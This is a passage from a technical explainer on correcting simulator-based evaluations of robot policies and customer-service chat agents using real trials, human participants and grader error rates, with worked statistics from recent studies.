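In the reverse task, moving the eggplant from the sink to a basket, the same policy succeeded in 45 of 50 simulated trials and 7 of 50 real ones. The arm, scene and object were the same, yet the real-minus-simulated difference went from +82 points to −76. Averaged over both tasks, the policy scored 51% in simulation and 54% in reality, so the averages alone would make the simulator look accurate.

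*AutoEval* does not explain these results beyond its general point that the gaps affect policies unequally, and none of its experiments isolates the difference that mattered. Unfamiliar images may have contributed, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because the policy did very well in the basket task, which used the same simulated scene.

### Checks with the anchors already collected

The easiest check uses *held-out anchors*, which are pairs the engineer sets aside at random before fitting the correction. Afterwards, the engineer compares them with the corrected simulator. This check is most useful for corrections with many adjustable parts, such as a discrepancy curve or a trained model, because these can fit the noise in the anchors. With few pairs, the engineer can leave out each one in turn and predict it from the rest. The check is weak if the held-out set is small. In the company's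 example, the average difference over 10 held-out pairs would have a standard error of about 13 points.

If the correction comes with a margin of uncertainty, the engineer should also check its *coverage*, which is how often the stated intervals contain the held-out results. About 90% of results should fall inside 90% intervals, provided the intervals allow for noise in the held-out results. Twenty results are enough to detect a very bad method, but not a moderately bad one. Suppose a method fails the check if its 90% intervals contain 15 or fewer of the 20 results. A sound method would fail only about 4% of the time, but a method whose intervals actually cover 80% of results would still pass about 63% of the time.

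Both checks test whether the correction holds for new cases on robots that the engineer has already measured. To imitate the arrival of E, the engineer has to leave out one whole system, fit the correction to the others and predict the one left out. The results in *AutoEval* allow this for the drawer-closing task. The third column shows each simulated rate plus the average real-minus-simulated difference of the other five policies.

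| Policy left out | Simulated | Corrected from the other five | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 4% | 12% | 92% |
| Open π<sub>0</sub> | 48% | 65% | 90% |
| MiniVLA | 46% | 61% | 98% |
| SuSIE | 82% | 100% (capped) | 26% |
| Octo | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| SuSIE-LL | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The correction brings three policies closer to their real rates and moves the other three further away. The average error rises from 40 points without the correction to about 45 with it. Fitting one correction to all six policies would have added 21 points to each, and the remaining signed errors would have averaged exactly zero. Only leaving whole policies out of the fit shows that the correction does not reduce the average error for a new policy.

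The engineer should leave related systems out of the fit together. For example, SuSIE-LL is the low-level part of SuSIE running on its own, and two versions of a product may share most of their software. If one version stays in the fit while the engineer predicts the other, the test only measures how well the correction works for a closely related system. If E comes from a new manufacturer, the engineer should leave out all the robots from one manufacturer at a time.

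A correction that passes these checks can still go out of date if the floor wears, the supplier changes the robot's software, or someone updates the simulator. The company can detect such changes by repeating a fixed set of real trials at intervals and after every update. Including an old robot with unchanged software helps find the cause. If its results change too, the environment or the measuring equipment has probably changed.

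*AutoEval* repeated the real tests of two policies on three tasks after two months, during which the robots had run for about 200 hours. No result changed by more than 3 successes in 50, or 6 percentage points. This is reassuring, but chance alone can produce a difference of up to 20 percentage points between two sets of 50 trials, so a repeat of this size can detect only large changes.

### Simulators that agreed better with reality

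Newer simulators have produced much closer agreement. Jain and colleagues build a simulated scene from a two- to five-minute video of the real one. They use *Gaussian splatting*, which represents the scene as many small, flat, coloured discs and can show it from any angle, including a wrist camera's. They also extract a solid surface from the discs for the physics engine and generate 3D models of movable objects from photographs. Recording the scene takes 5 to 10 minutes, and processing usually takes less than half an hour.

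To get the best results, Jain and colleagues needed both accurate images and a brief round of training for each policy on a small set of simulated demonstrations, which helped it adapt to simulated images. The demonstrations did not have to come from the scene or task of the later test. Across a range of real scenes, the correlation between simulated and real results averaged 0.9. The simulated results also correlated at 0.98 with the policies' scores in RoboArena, a large benchmark on real robots.

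These correlations support using the simulator to rank policies in scenes it was not tuned for. As with the simulated arms of Li and colleagues, the correlations do not show that the success rates themselves are right.

Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *R2S-Eval*, report the rates themselves, for six policies on seven tasks with a two-armed humanoid robot. They matched the simulator's robot, cameras, objects and starting positions to the real set-up. These are the averages over the seven tasks:

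| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 65.7% | 64.9% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 63.6% | 64.5% |
| π<sub>0</sub> | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| OpenVLA | 7.1% | 5.3% |
| NORA-Long | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| SmolVLA | 2.1% | 1.6% |

The largest gap for any policy on any task was 7 points. The ranking was also correct, though much of it was easy to get right because three policies succeeded more than half the time and the other three almost never did.

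The simulated and real rates agree more closely than we would expect even if the simulator were perfect. All the real rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 real trials per policy and task. With so few trials, chance alone should have produced an average gap of about 8 points for the three better policies, but the reported average is 2.5 points. Independent trials would almost never agree this well, so it is unclear how large the gaps would be for a seventh policy.

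The policies tested in the simulator also differed slightly from those on the real robot. Wang and colleagues replayed 3,525 recorded real movements in the simulator, kept the 3,445 they could make succeed, and used this kind of simulated data to adapt each policy before testing it. They acknowledge that the adapted version is a different policy and that its rank is a stand-in for the original's. This is reasonable for comparing training methods, but a company checking whether a particular robot is safe would be testing a modified copy, and it may be unable to make one if the supplier does not share the software. The adaptation could also remove a weakness that the test should find.

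### Selecting designs with the simulator

Developers often use a simulator to choose a design as well as to grade it. This makes the chosen design's score too high, even if the simulator is right on average. Suppose the company compares many braking programs. Their real success rates average 74%, with a standard deviation *a* of 4 points. The corrected simulator's error averages zero over all programs, with a standard deviation *b* of 4 points. The company simulates enough runs to make random scatter negligible.

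The program with the highest simulated score is probably better than average, but the simulator has probably also overestimated it. If real rates and errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected overestimate is

(simulated score − average) × *b*² / (*a*² + *b*²)

With *a* and *b* equal, half of the winner's lead over the average is error.

| Programs compared | Simulated score of the winner | Its expected real rate | Overestimate |
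|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 74.0% | 0 points |
| 10 | 82.7% | 78.4% | 4.4 points |
| 100 | 88.2% | 81.1% | 7.1 points |
| 1,000 | 92.3% | 83.2% | 9.2 points |

Comparing more programs finds a better one, but the winner's score becomes less trustworthy. A search that improves one design step by step can do worse than this table suggests. If the simulated tyres grip too well, every change that relies on grip raises the score, so the search moves towards designs that need more grip than the real floor provides.

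*RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect in hand-built robots. AI coding agents designed small robots, each with a fixed motor program, from standard parts, motors and a 3D-printed component. The robots had to cross one of ten obstacles, such as a gap, a rope or a seesaw, at three levels of difficulty. The agents could test their designs in a simulator, and the researchers built the ones that passed.

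The first simulator relied on public data about the parts. Of 22 initial designs, 15 passed in simulation, but none of them crossed its real course in 44 attempts in total. Tyres slipped, joints separated and gears lifted out of mesh. An agent then recalibrated the simulator by asking the researchers for simple measurements and comparing videos of real and simulated runs. One pin, for example, turned out to resist a torque of 4.5 newton-millimetres instead of the assumed 24.5.

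After the recalibration, the simulator correctly predicted 35 of 38 real runs, including 9 of the 10 that the researchers had reserved for validation. The reserved runs were not a fully independent check, because the agent kept a change to the simulator only if it also held up on them.

The agents then used the new simulator to create new designs. Of those that passed, 66% crossed the real course. Nehme and colleagues built 135 robots in total, but their reported percentages imply that the 66% refers to 57 of 86 designs. A design counted as a real success if it crossed in any of up to three attempts.

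The drop from 90% to 66% could be partly chance, since 9 of 10 is compatible with a true rate as low as 55.5%. The two figures also measure different things. The first counts all correct predictions, including those of failure, while the second covers only designs that passed in the simulator. Suppose a simulator passes 90% of the designs that really work and 10% of those that don't. Then 90% of its passes will hold in reality if half of all designs work, but only 50% will if one design in ten works. The share of passes that held in *RoboBuilder* also fell as the course got harder, from 77% at the easiest level to 68% and then 42%.

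Nehme and colleagues sent the failures from the two easier levels back to the agents, with videos. An agent could make a small change to its own copy of the simulator, but only if the change made the failed design fail there too. One agent had seen its design's wheels spin against a ridge and lowered the friction of hard plastic from 0.39 to 0.30. Each agent's new design had to pass in at least three of five simulations with varied motor speed, torque and other uncertain settings, which makes it harder to exploit one particular error.

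After one round of redesign, the number of failures fell from 18 to 5, and the share of designs that worked in reality rose from 73% to 93%. But the agents had already watched a failure on the same course, so the 93% is not an estimate of how often a new design would work. No one checked the individual simulator changes against the other filmed runs either.

The delivery company therefore cannot use pairs from randomly chosen braking programs to certify the program that scores best in simulation. It has to run new real trials of that program. If it wants to keep improving the program, it also needs to collect new anchors during the search, because each round may lead to designs that depend on a part of the simulator the earlier anchors never tested.

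### When the new system has no anchors

Sometimes the company needs a number for E before E has made any real deliveries. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) shows how to get a range for that number from earlier projects. In the paper, a *task* is a quantity to estimate together with the population it describes, such as the success rate of one robot in one building. Each earlier task has both real and simulated results, so the gap between them is known, but the new task has only simulated results.

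In a simplified version, the company has tested 19 earlier robots both ways. It ignores the direction of each gap and sorts the sizes, in percentage points:

1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 12

The 18th smallest gap is 9 points. If E scores 80% in the simulator, the company can state a range of 71% to 89% with 90% confidence.

If nothing distinguishes E from the earlier robots, its unknown gap is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when ranked with the other 19 gaps from smallest to largest. It is larger than the 18th smallest of the old gaps only if it takes place 19 or 20, which has a probability of 2 in 20. This argument works however inaccurate the simulator is, although a worse simulator leads to a wider range. It also does not require the gaps to follow a normal distribution.

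For *T* earlier tasks and a permitted risk β, the company sorts the gaps from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (*T* + 1)(1 − β), rounded up. With only robots A to D, the largest of the four gaps gives an 80% bound, the highest confidence level possible. A 95% bound needs at least 19 earlier robots, and a 99% bound needs at least 99.

Tan and Zrnic mainly use gaps with their signs, which lets the range shift to one side if the simulator tends to be too optimistic. If the company's signed gaps run from −12 to +2, the 90% range for E is 68% to 82%. The simplified version also treats each past gap as exactly known, so its range covers the result that a real test like the earlier ones would have shown. To cover the true success rate, the full method first puts a confidence interval around every past gap and around the new simulated score. It then adds up the permitted risks:

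P(range contains the true value) ≥ 1 − (α<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub> + α<sub>3</sub>)

Here α<sub>1</sub> is the risk for the new simulated score, α<sub>2</sub> the risk for the interval around a single gap, and α<sub>3</sub> the risk in the ranking step. We can easily do many simulated runs, so α<sub>1</sub> can be tiny.

Tan and Zrnic demonstrate the method on an American election survey in which people rate groups from 0 to 100. A language model answered in place of the respondents. They used 33 ratings from the previous wave of the survey as earlier tasks and aimed for intervals that would contain the true average 85% of the time. Intervals that treated the model's answers as real data were far too narrow and missed the true averages. Intervals based on the gaps between the model's answers and the real ones in the earlier tasks were wider and contained the true averages about as often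 as intended.

The method assumes *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the order of the old and new tasks would not change the probability of any pattern in the results. Successive waves of the same survey come fairly close to meeting this assumption. Robot E would violate it if E were the first robot with a wrist camera, or if the company had picked E because it scored best in the simulator, while the earlier robots had been ordinary purchases.

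If the tasks are only roughly exchangeable, the company can give less weight to the earlier robots that least resemble E. Tan and Zrnic prove that coverage then falls by at most an amount that depends on how far the tasks are from exchangeable. But that amount also depends on the new task's unobserved gap, so the company cannot calculate it and has to judge how similar the robots are. Lower weights also widen the range. If all 19 robots are given half weight, the 90% bound in the simplified version rises from the 18th smallest gap to the largest, 12 points.

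Even if exchangeability holds, the 90% is an average over tasks. The range might contain the true value for nearly all slow robots and hardly any fast ones. The 90% is also an average over possible histories. If the company's 19 recorded gaps happen to be unusually small, its range will be too narrow for many later robots. About 8% of possible 19-gap histories would produce a range that holds for fewer than 80% of new systems.

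The results in *AutoEval* show that misses can be concentrated in one policy. They contain 24 gaps, from six policies on four tasks. One can leave out each policy in turn and calculate a 90% bound from the 20 gaps of the other five. Across the six rounds, 3 of the 24 gaps exceed their bound, close to the intended 10%. But two of the three belong to Open π<sub>0</sub>, so the bound fails for half of that policy's tasks. The bounds are also between 56 and 82 points, too wide to be useful. Counting all 20 gaps as separate evidence also overstates the evidence, because five policies provide only five examples of how the error varies between policies.

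A few real trials of E would help a lot. Tan and Zrnic suggest calculating one range from past gaps and another from the new real trials, each with half of the permitted risk, and keeping only the overlap. For the company, the 95% bound from past gaps is 12 points, which gives 68% to 92%. If E then succeeds in 13 of 20 real deliveries, the exact 95% interval is 41% to 85%. The overlap, 68% to 85%, contains E's real success rate with at least 90% confidence. If the two ranges did not overlap, at least one would be wrong, and the company should suspect that E differs from the 19 earlier robots.

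## Agent benchmarks: simulated users and automatic graders checked against people

Suppose the delivery company also introduces a chat agent that answers customers' messages and rebooks missed deliveries. Before letting it talk to real customers, the company could test it as *τ-bench* does, with a language model playing the customer and a program checking whether the agent succeeded.

### Two stand-ins in one test

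*τ-bench* has 115 retail tasks, such as returning an order, and 50 airline tasks, such as changing a booking. After each conversation, the grading program checks whether the shop's or airline's database is in the one state that counts as correct. For some tasks, it also searches the agent's replies for information the customer asked for. The agent's tools act on an actual database, so nobody has to simulate their responses.

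The simulated customer and the grading program both stand in for people, and a tester can anchor each of them separately. Let S be the success rate with the simulated customer and the automatic grader, H the rate with human customers and the same grader, and T the rate with human customers and a trusted human judgement of success. Then

T − S = (H − S) + (T − H)

The first bracket is the error due to the simulated customer, and the second is the error due to the grader. An experiment that replaces only the customer measures only the first.

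### People in the customer's place

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer. They collected three conversations for each of the 165 tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent, then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with real participants, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complex instructions.

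One of the retail tasks shows how a simulator can make the agent's work easier. The customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later could not say which order it was. That conversation took eight turns, while GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and finished in three. Over all tasks, 29.0% of the participants' messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, and about 15% contained a polite expression, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's.

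Zhou and colleagues combine six such comparisons into a *User-Sim Index* from 0 to 100. Four of them concern behaviour: communication style, how the customer gives out information, how the customer asks for clarification, and reactions to errors. For each measured feature, with a value M for the simulator and H for people, the score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

With the rounded shares for politeness, GPT-4o gets 100 × 2 × 15/(49 + 15) = 47. The fifth part compares the simulator's ratings of the agent with the participants' ratings. The sixth compares success rates. It sorts the tasks into five bands of difficulty and averages the gap between simulated and human success:

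outcome gap = Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub>/N) |S<sub>b</sub> − H<sub>b</sub>|

where n<sub>b</sub> of the N tasks are in band *b*. The index is the plain average of the six parts, with the outcome gap subtracted from 100. People score 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0.

| Customer | User-Sim Index | Communication style | Outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|
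| People, compared with one another | 92.7 | 87.4 | 8.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 45.1 | 11.9 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 47.3 | 17.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 31.5 | 9.6 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 26.4 | 8.1 points |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks 28th of 31 on the index, but the gap between its success rates and people's was as small as the gap between different groups of participants. (Chance differences in either direction count as positive, so the gap between groups is above zero.) GPT-5.1 has the third-highest index in this table but the largest outcome gap. A company that needs a success rate should choose its simulator by the outcome gap and use the index's other parts to find what is unrealistic in the conversations.

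Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, reach a similar conclusion. They compared several user-simulation methods against 483 of the human conversations from this study. The methods that sounded most human did not always best reproduce the agent's successes and failures.

Zhou and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the ranking of five simulators stayed largely the same. But they compared these runs with the original human conversations, in which people had talked to GPT-5.2, so the experiment doesn't show whether an offset measured with one agent would correct another agent's score.

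### Why one offset misleads

Seshadri and colleagues found that replacing one simulated customer with another changed the same agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, so a fixed offset used to correct the simulated rate can apply to only one simulator. Even with a single simulator, the error varied with task difficulty.

They sorted retail tasks into six levels by how many of five simulated runs the agent succeeded in, from none to all five, and chose three tasks from each level. GPT-4o played both the agent and the customer. The table compares the simulated results with those of the participants in the United States. The last column shows the result of adding the overall difference of −4.8 points to every simulated rate.

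| Simulated success | Human success | Human minus simulated | After one overall offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.8% | +30.8 points | −4.8% |
| 60% | 39.0% | −21.0 points | 55.2% |
| Other four levels, average 60% | 50.4% | −9.6 points | 55.2% |
| All six levels, average 50% | 45.2% | −4.8 points | 45.2% |

The offset is right for the overall average by construction. For the hardest tasks, it moves the estimate in the wrong direction, to an impossible negative rate. For the tasks at 60%, it removes less than a quarter of the error. If the company's customers mostly send difficult requests, the simulated score with this offset would be much too low.

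Part of the large error on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers sorted them. If the agent would succeed at a task in 30% of simulated runs, it has about a 17% chance of failing five times in a row (0.7⁵). Some tasks in the lowest group may therefore only have looked impossible, and the agent would have done better on them with human users even if the simulator had been perfect. Sorting cannot explain the error in the 60% group. The average over all retail tasks was about 68%, so chance should have made the human results in that group higher than 60%, but they were lower. A tester can avoid the problem by sorting the tasks with one set of simulated runs and measuring the error with a fresh set.

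The error also differed between groups of people. Every group did tasks drawn from the same pool of 18 tasks, for which the simulated success rate was 50%. The participants from outside the United States were all aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Human success | Human minus simulated | Average gap per difficulty level |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, white, Standard American English | 50.6% | +0.6 points | 11.7 points |
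| US, Black, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | −10.6 points | 20.3 points |
| India | 46.2% | −3.8 points | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | −6.5 points | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | −6.3 points | 17.6 points |

The average for the first group looks almost perfect only because errors in opposite directions cancel. The difference between the two American groups remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% and 33.4%), though the group with 33.4% had only 22 participants. The two American groups differ in both race and dialect, so the study cannot separate the effect of how people write from other differences between them. The differences between countries could be due to chance.

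The remedy is to calculate a separate rectifier for each stratum, meaning each combination of difficulty and customer group that matters, and weight the results by how common each stratum is among real customers:

corrected rate = Σ<sub>g</sub> w<sub>g</sub> (S<sub>g</sub> + r<sub>g</sub>)

Here w<sub>g</sub> is the stratum's share of real conversations, S<sub>g</sub> is its simulated success rate and r<sub>g</sub> is its rectifier. With only the two American groups as strata, the corrected rate is 48.4% for a company with 80% of its customers in the first group and 41.6% for a company with 80% in the second. The simulated rate is 50% for both.

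Six levels of difficulty and five groups of people make 30 strata, and most of them would contain too few conversations for a useful estimate. The company should define a few broad strata before it looks at the results and include many different tasks in each one. With only three tasks per level, as in this study, the company would learn little about the next task of similar difficulty, even from hundreds of participants.

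Agents can also fail for different reasons with simulated customers than with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the failures with people. In 62% of the failures with people, they blamed the customer alone, for example for misunderstanding the task or following only part of it. A developer who studies only simulated failures may spend too much effort on the agent's execution and too little on helping confused customers.

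### Rewriting the customer

Telling the simulator to behave more like a person narrowed the gap for some groups and widened it for others. When Seshadri and colleagues instructed it to be polite just once or twice in each conversation, the average gap shrank by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 6.2 points for Indian participants, but grew by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. The instruction also changed the difficulty level of 11 of the 18 tasks. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and city from a particular country reduced the gap for India by 7.9 points and increased it for Kenya by 8.6.

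Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a longer instruction, asking GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The outcome gap grew from 18 to 29 points. This was one small experiment with one model, so a better instruction may exist, but the company would need human conversations to recognise it.

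In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace general instructions with examples of how individual people write. They used GPT-4o to build 7,275 user profiles from real conversations between people and chatbots. Each profile contains up to 15 instructions, such as to repeat words for emphasis, with quotations from that person's messages. The quotations are meant to keep the simulator from exaggerating, because simulators told only to be angry or upset may overact and add stage directions.

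To test the profiles, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o imitate the users in 600 real conversations. A second copy of GPT-4o judged whether each imitation matched the original on five aspects. The researchers removed quotations that came from the conversation being tested, so that the simulator couldn't copy it. The match rate rose from 24.2% without profiles to 45.3% with them. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time either way. The average for the other four aspects rose from 7% to 33%, so even with profiles the imitations still failed to match on these aspects about two-thirds of the time. Human judges might have applied a stricter or looser standard.

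The profiles also changed the scores on *τ-bench*. Averaged over six simulators, the agent's success rate fell by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 points on retail tasks, but the effect ranged from −15.5 to +7.3 points depending on the simulator and the type of task. Simulated customers tend to be too easy, so lower scores could be more realistic. However, no people took part in these runs, and without a human success rate there is no way to tell which changes brought the score closer to reality.

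As part of their test, Kantharuban and Mueller compared outcomes from simulated users with outcomes from people. Their system condenses a conversation into a list of numbers that represents the user's behaviour and style, then turns those numbers into instructions for a simulator. Although the system was not trained on successes or failures, they report that its simulated users reproduced human success rates and the agent's typical failures more faithfully than other persona-based methods did.

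The system has two modes. The first condenses a finished human conversation and replays the same task with a simulator that imitates that person. Information about how the conversation ended may leak into the imitation, because training reduces this leakage but may not eliminate it. The second mode generates new users without looking at the human conversations in the test, so good results in this mode are stronger evidence for a company that has no human conversations for its own tasks.

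### Customers who lose interest

The human participants in all the *τ-bench* comparisons were given a goal, such as getting a refund. They could become confused or annoyed, but they had no reason to abandon that goal. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) studied real customers, who could lose interest. He used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a partner for their child. In 793 of them, the customer eventually paid.

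Chen stopped 374 of these conversations at up to three points each and had a language model write the customer's next message. Another language model rated the interest shown in the real message and the simulated one, from 0 for resisting to 4 for deciding to buy. The difference between the two ratings shows how much the simulator overstates the customer's interest. Errors cannot build up from one message to the next because the earlier conversation is always real.

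| Simulator | Customers who later paid | Customers who did not | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | +0.09 | +0.40 | 0.30 |
| Told that it may lose interest | −0.19 | +0.10 | 0.29 |

With the standard instructions, the simulator showed about the right level of interest when playing buyers but too much when playing non-buyers. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for simulated ones. Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient changed the average error from +0.24 to −0.04, but the difference between the groups hardly changed, because the simulator resisted more in general, including when it played people who went on to buy. Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to act uninterested but had not learned which people should be uninterested.

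The difference between the groups is a harsh test, though, because even a perfect simulator could fail it. Two customers might have had identical conversations so far, but one has the money and will reply with interest, at level 3, while the other has just lost her job and will refuse, at level 0. A simulator given only the conversation can do no better than produce each reply half the time, for an average of 1.5. That is 1.5 too low for the buyer and 1.5 too high for the non-buyer, even though the overall distribution of replies is exactly right. Chen argues that the simulator lacks the right behaviour, not information, because it has the same history as the customer. But customers also know their own circumstances, so his results do not show how much of the 0.29 a better simulator could remove. A statistical model that predicts the next reply from the same history would be a fairer standard.

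Another of Chen's results avoids this problem because it doesn't sort customers by what they did later. After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real customers but 75.2% of simulated ones seemed to be considering a purchase. After a neutral question, the two percentages were almost the same. A developer who used this simulator to improve a sales agent would therefore conclude that pitching works much better than it does. Chen reports this comparison only for the standard instructions, so it is unclear whether telling simulated customers that they may lose interest would correct the error.

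For a corrected average, a simulator has to make the right share of simulated customers leave, and its customers have to respond to the agent's behaviour as people would. It doesn't have to predict which individuals will leave, but if it can't, real and simulated outcomes correlate less within pairs, and the company gains less precision from its simulated runs.

Chen's evidence comes from one service and one language, and no person checked the ratings of interest. When he replaced the rating model with one from a different family, the difference between the groups was slightly larger.

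### Correcting a grader with known error rates

The second stand-in is the grader. Two numbers describe its errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly successful conversations that it passes, and *specificity* is the share of true failures that it fails. If π is the true success rate, the grader passes

p = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts the successes it recognises and the second the failures it lets through. Solving for π gives

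π = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.75 passed 60% of the company's test conversations. The true success rate is (0.60 + 0.75 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.35/0.70 = 50%. In 1,000 conversations, the grader would pass 475 of the 500 successes and 125 of the 500 failures, for a total of 600, or 60%.

The company could also compare the grader with people on a random sample and add the average difference, as it did with its robot. That works for one agent, but the difference changes with the agent's success rate even if the grader stays the same:

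| True success rate | Passed by the grader | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 39% | 19 points |
| 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| 80% | 81% | 1 point |

A weak agent produces more failures, so the grader has more chances to pass one by mistake. The grader's errors also make agents look more alike, shrinking a true difference of 60 points between the first and last rows to 42. The formula uses the same two error rates for all three rows. This is its main advantage for evaluating a new agent, as long as the grader makes the same kinds of errors on that agent's conversations.

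That condition can fail badly. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an audit in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline tasks. This can happen when the grader checks the final database and the correct outcome leaves it unchanged, for example because the agent should have refused the request. With the error rates above, the formula would give the idle agent a true success rate of 19%, though it helped no one. Three of the four benchmarks Caban examined score with a single fixed rule. Such a rule gives the same result the same score every time, but that score can be wrong.

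The error rates themselves come from conversations that people have graded, and small samples leave them uncertain. Zhou and colleagues provide an example from the quality control of their own study. They had GPT-5 decide whether each participant had played the customer properly, and one of the researchers labelled 51 conversations by hand:

| | Good according to the researcher | Bad according to the researcher |
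|---|---|---|
| Accepted by GPT-5 | 34 | 2 |
| Rejected by GPT-5 | 6 | 9 |

The sensitivity is 34/40 = 0.85 and the specificity is 9/11 = 0.82. If GPT-5 accepted 70% of a new batch, the formula would give 78% as the share of good conversations. But because the sample has only 11 bad conversations, the exact 95% interval for the specificity runs from 48% to 98%. Even if the sensitivity were known exactly, the corrected share could be anywhere from 55% to 82%. A random sample of conversations from a good agent contains few failures, so the company should have people grade extra conversations that GPT-5 rejected, and weight them to correct for the oversampling.

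Zhou and colleagues also used this check to filter the human reference data, keeping only the conversations that GPT-5 accepted. In the sample, GPT-5 rejected 6 of 40 good conversations. If those came mostly from terse or confusing participants, the remaining conversations are tidier than usual, and the study may understate how much simulators differ from people.

### Whose judgement counts as correct

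The company needs to define success before it can measure a grader's error rates. Zhou and colleagues asked their participants whether the agent had completed the task. The participants said yes in 70.6% of the conversations that the database check had failed, and they judged 33% of the conversations it had passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. If both figures use the same definition of success, participants were no more likely to report success when the check passed than when it failed. Sensitivity and specificity would then add up to about 1, so the formula would divide by a number close to zero and no correction would be possible.

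This does not necessarily mean that the database check is wrong. The check passed 81% of the conversations in which participants said company policy had prevented the agent from helping, presumably because refusing was correct. Customers may be disappointed by a correct refusal, and because they can't see the database, they may be satisfied with an agent that has cancelled the wrong order. The company might want to know both how often its agent follows the rules and how often customers feel helped, but these are separate target quantities, and each needs its own anchors.

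A language model's opinion can't easily replace the customer's either. When GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey as the participants, it rated the agent higher than they did, by 18% of the scale overall and by 55% on how human the agent seemed. It was slightly stricter than they were about whether the agent had completed the task.

*SWE-bench* gives coding agents real problems from software projects and runs automated tests on their solutions. Even if a change passes every test, the project's maintainers may refuse to merge it because it is hard to read or breaks something the tests do not cover. A test can also fail a correct change, for example if it expects the exact wording of an error message.

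A fair comparison of test results with maintainers' decisions needs a human baseline, because maintainers are not perfectly consistent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of an agent's 100 changes pass the tests and maintainers would merge 42 of the 100. The researchers also show the maintainers 50 human-written changes that the project had already accepted, without saying so, and the maintainers would merge only 40 of them. They therefore recognise about 80% of acceptable changes, and dividing by this rate gives 42/0.80 = 52.5 acceptable changes from the agent. This is the same correction formula as before, with the maintainers as the grader, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 1.

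In this example, the tests overestimate the agent by about 17 points, rather than the 28 that a direct comparison suggests. The result assumes that maintainers are equally strict with good changes from agents and from people, and never accept a bad one. If they accept 5% of bad changes, the agent's estimated success rate falls from 52.5% to 49.3%. The baseline can also be unfair to the agent, because people usually revise their changes after reviewers comment, while a benchmark often allows only one attempt.

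### What a correction would cost

The studies with human customers measured errors, and some tried to make the simulator more realistic. None corrected an agent's score and then checked the corrected score with new people. The offsets by difficulty and group follow directly from Seshadri and colleagues' results, but those results come from 18 tasks and one agent. A company that wants to use the offsets would have to collect its own anchors and test the offsets on a second agent.

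The delivery company can estimate how much of people's time it needs from that study, in which people took 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. Suppose it distinguishes two groups of customers and three levels of difficulty, which makes six strata. To know the human success rate in each stratum to within about 10 percentage points, it needs up to 96 conversations per stratum, or 576 in total. This assumes that each conversation uses a different task and that there are enough simulated runs to make their random variation negligible.

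| Item | Amount | Assumed pay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants, about 9.4 minutes per conversation | 90 hours | €15 per hour | €1,350 |
| Staff who grade each conversation, 5 minutes each | 48 hours | €30 per hour | €1,440 |

The total is just under €2,800, excluding recruitment fees and the cost of discarded conversations. The rates of pay and the grading time are invented, but the order of magnitude is probably right for simple customer service. If all six strata are equally common, the overall success rate would be accurate to within about 4 points. Reviewing code is far more expensive. If a maintainer needs an hour per change and costs €80 an hour, the 150 reviews in the merging example would cost €12,000.

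An existing support service can use its own records as a cheaper reference. In Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer*, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam proposes a "hang-up test" that compares simulated customers with such records before a company relies on the simulation. The test checks whether simulated customers give up, answer in fragments and push back as often as real ones, whether they react to the agent in the same way, and whether the same version of the agent does better with both groups. The records have to include dropped calls and chats that ended after one message, since completed conversations alone would leave out the people who hung up. Tallam does not report any results from the test.

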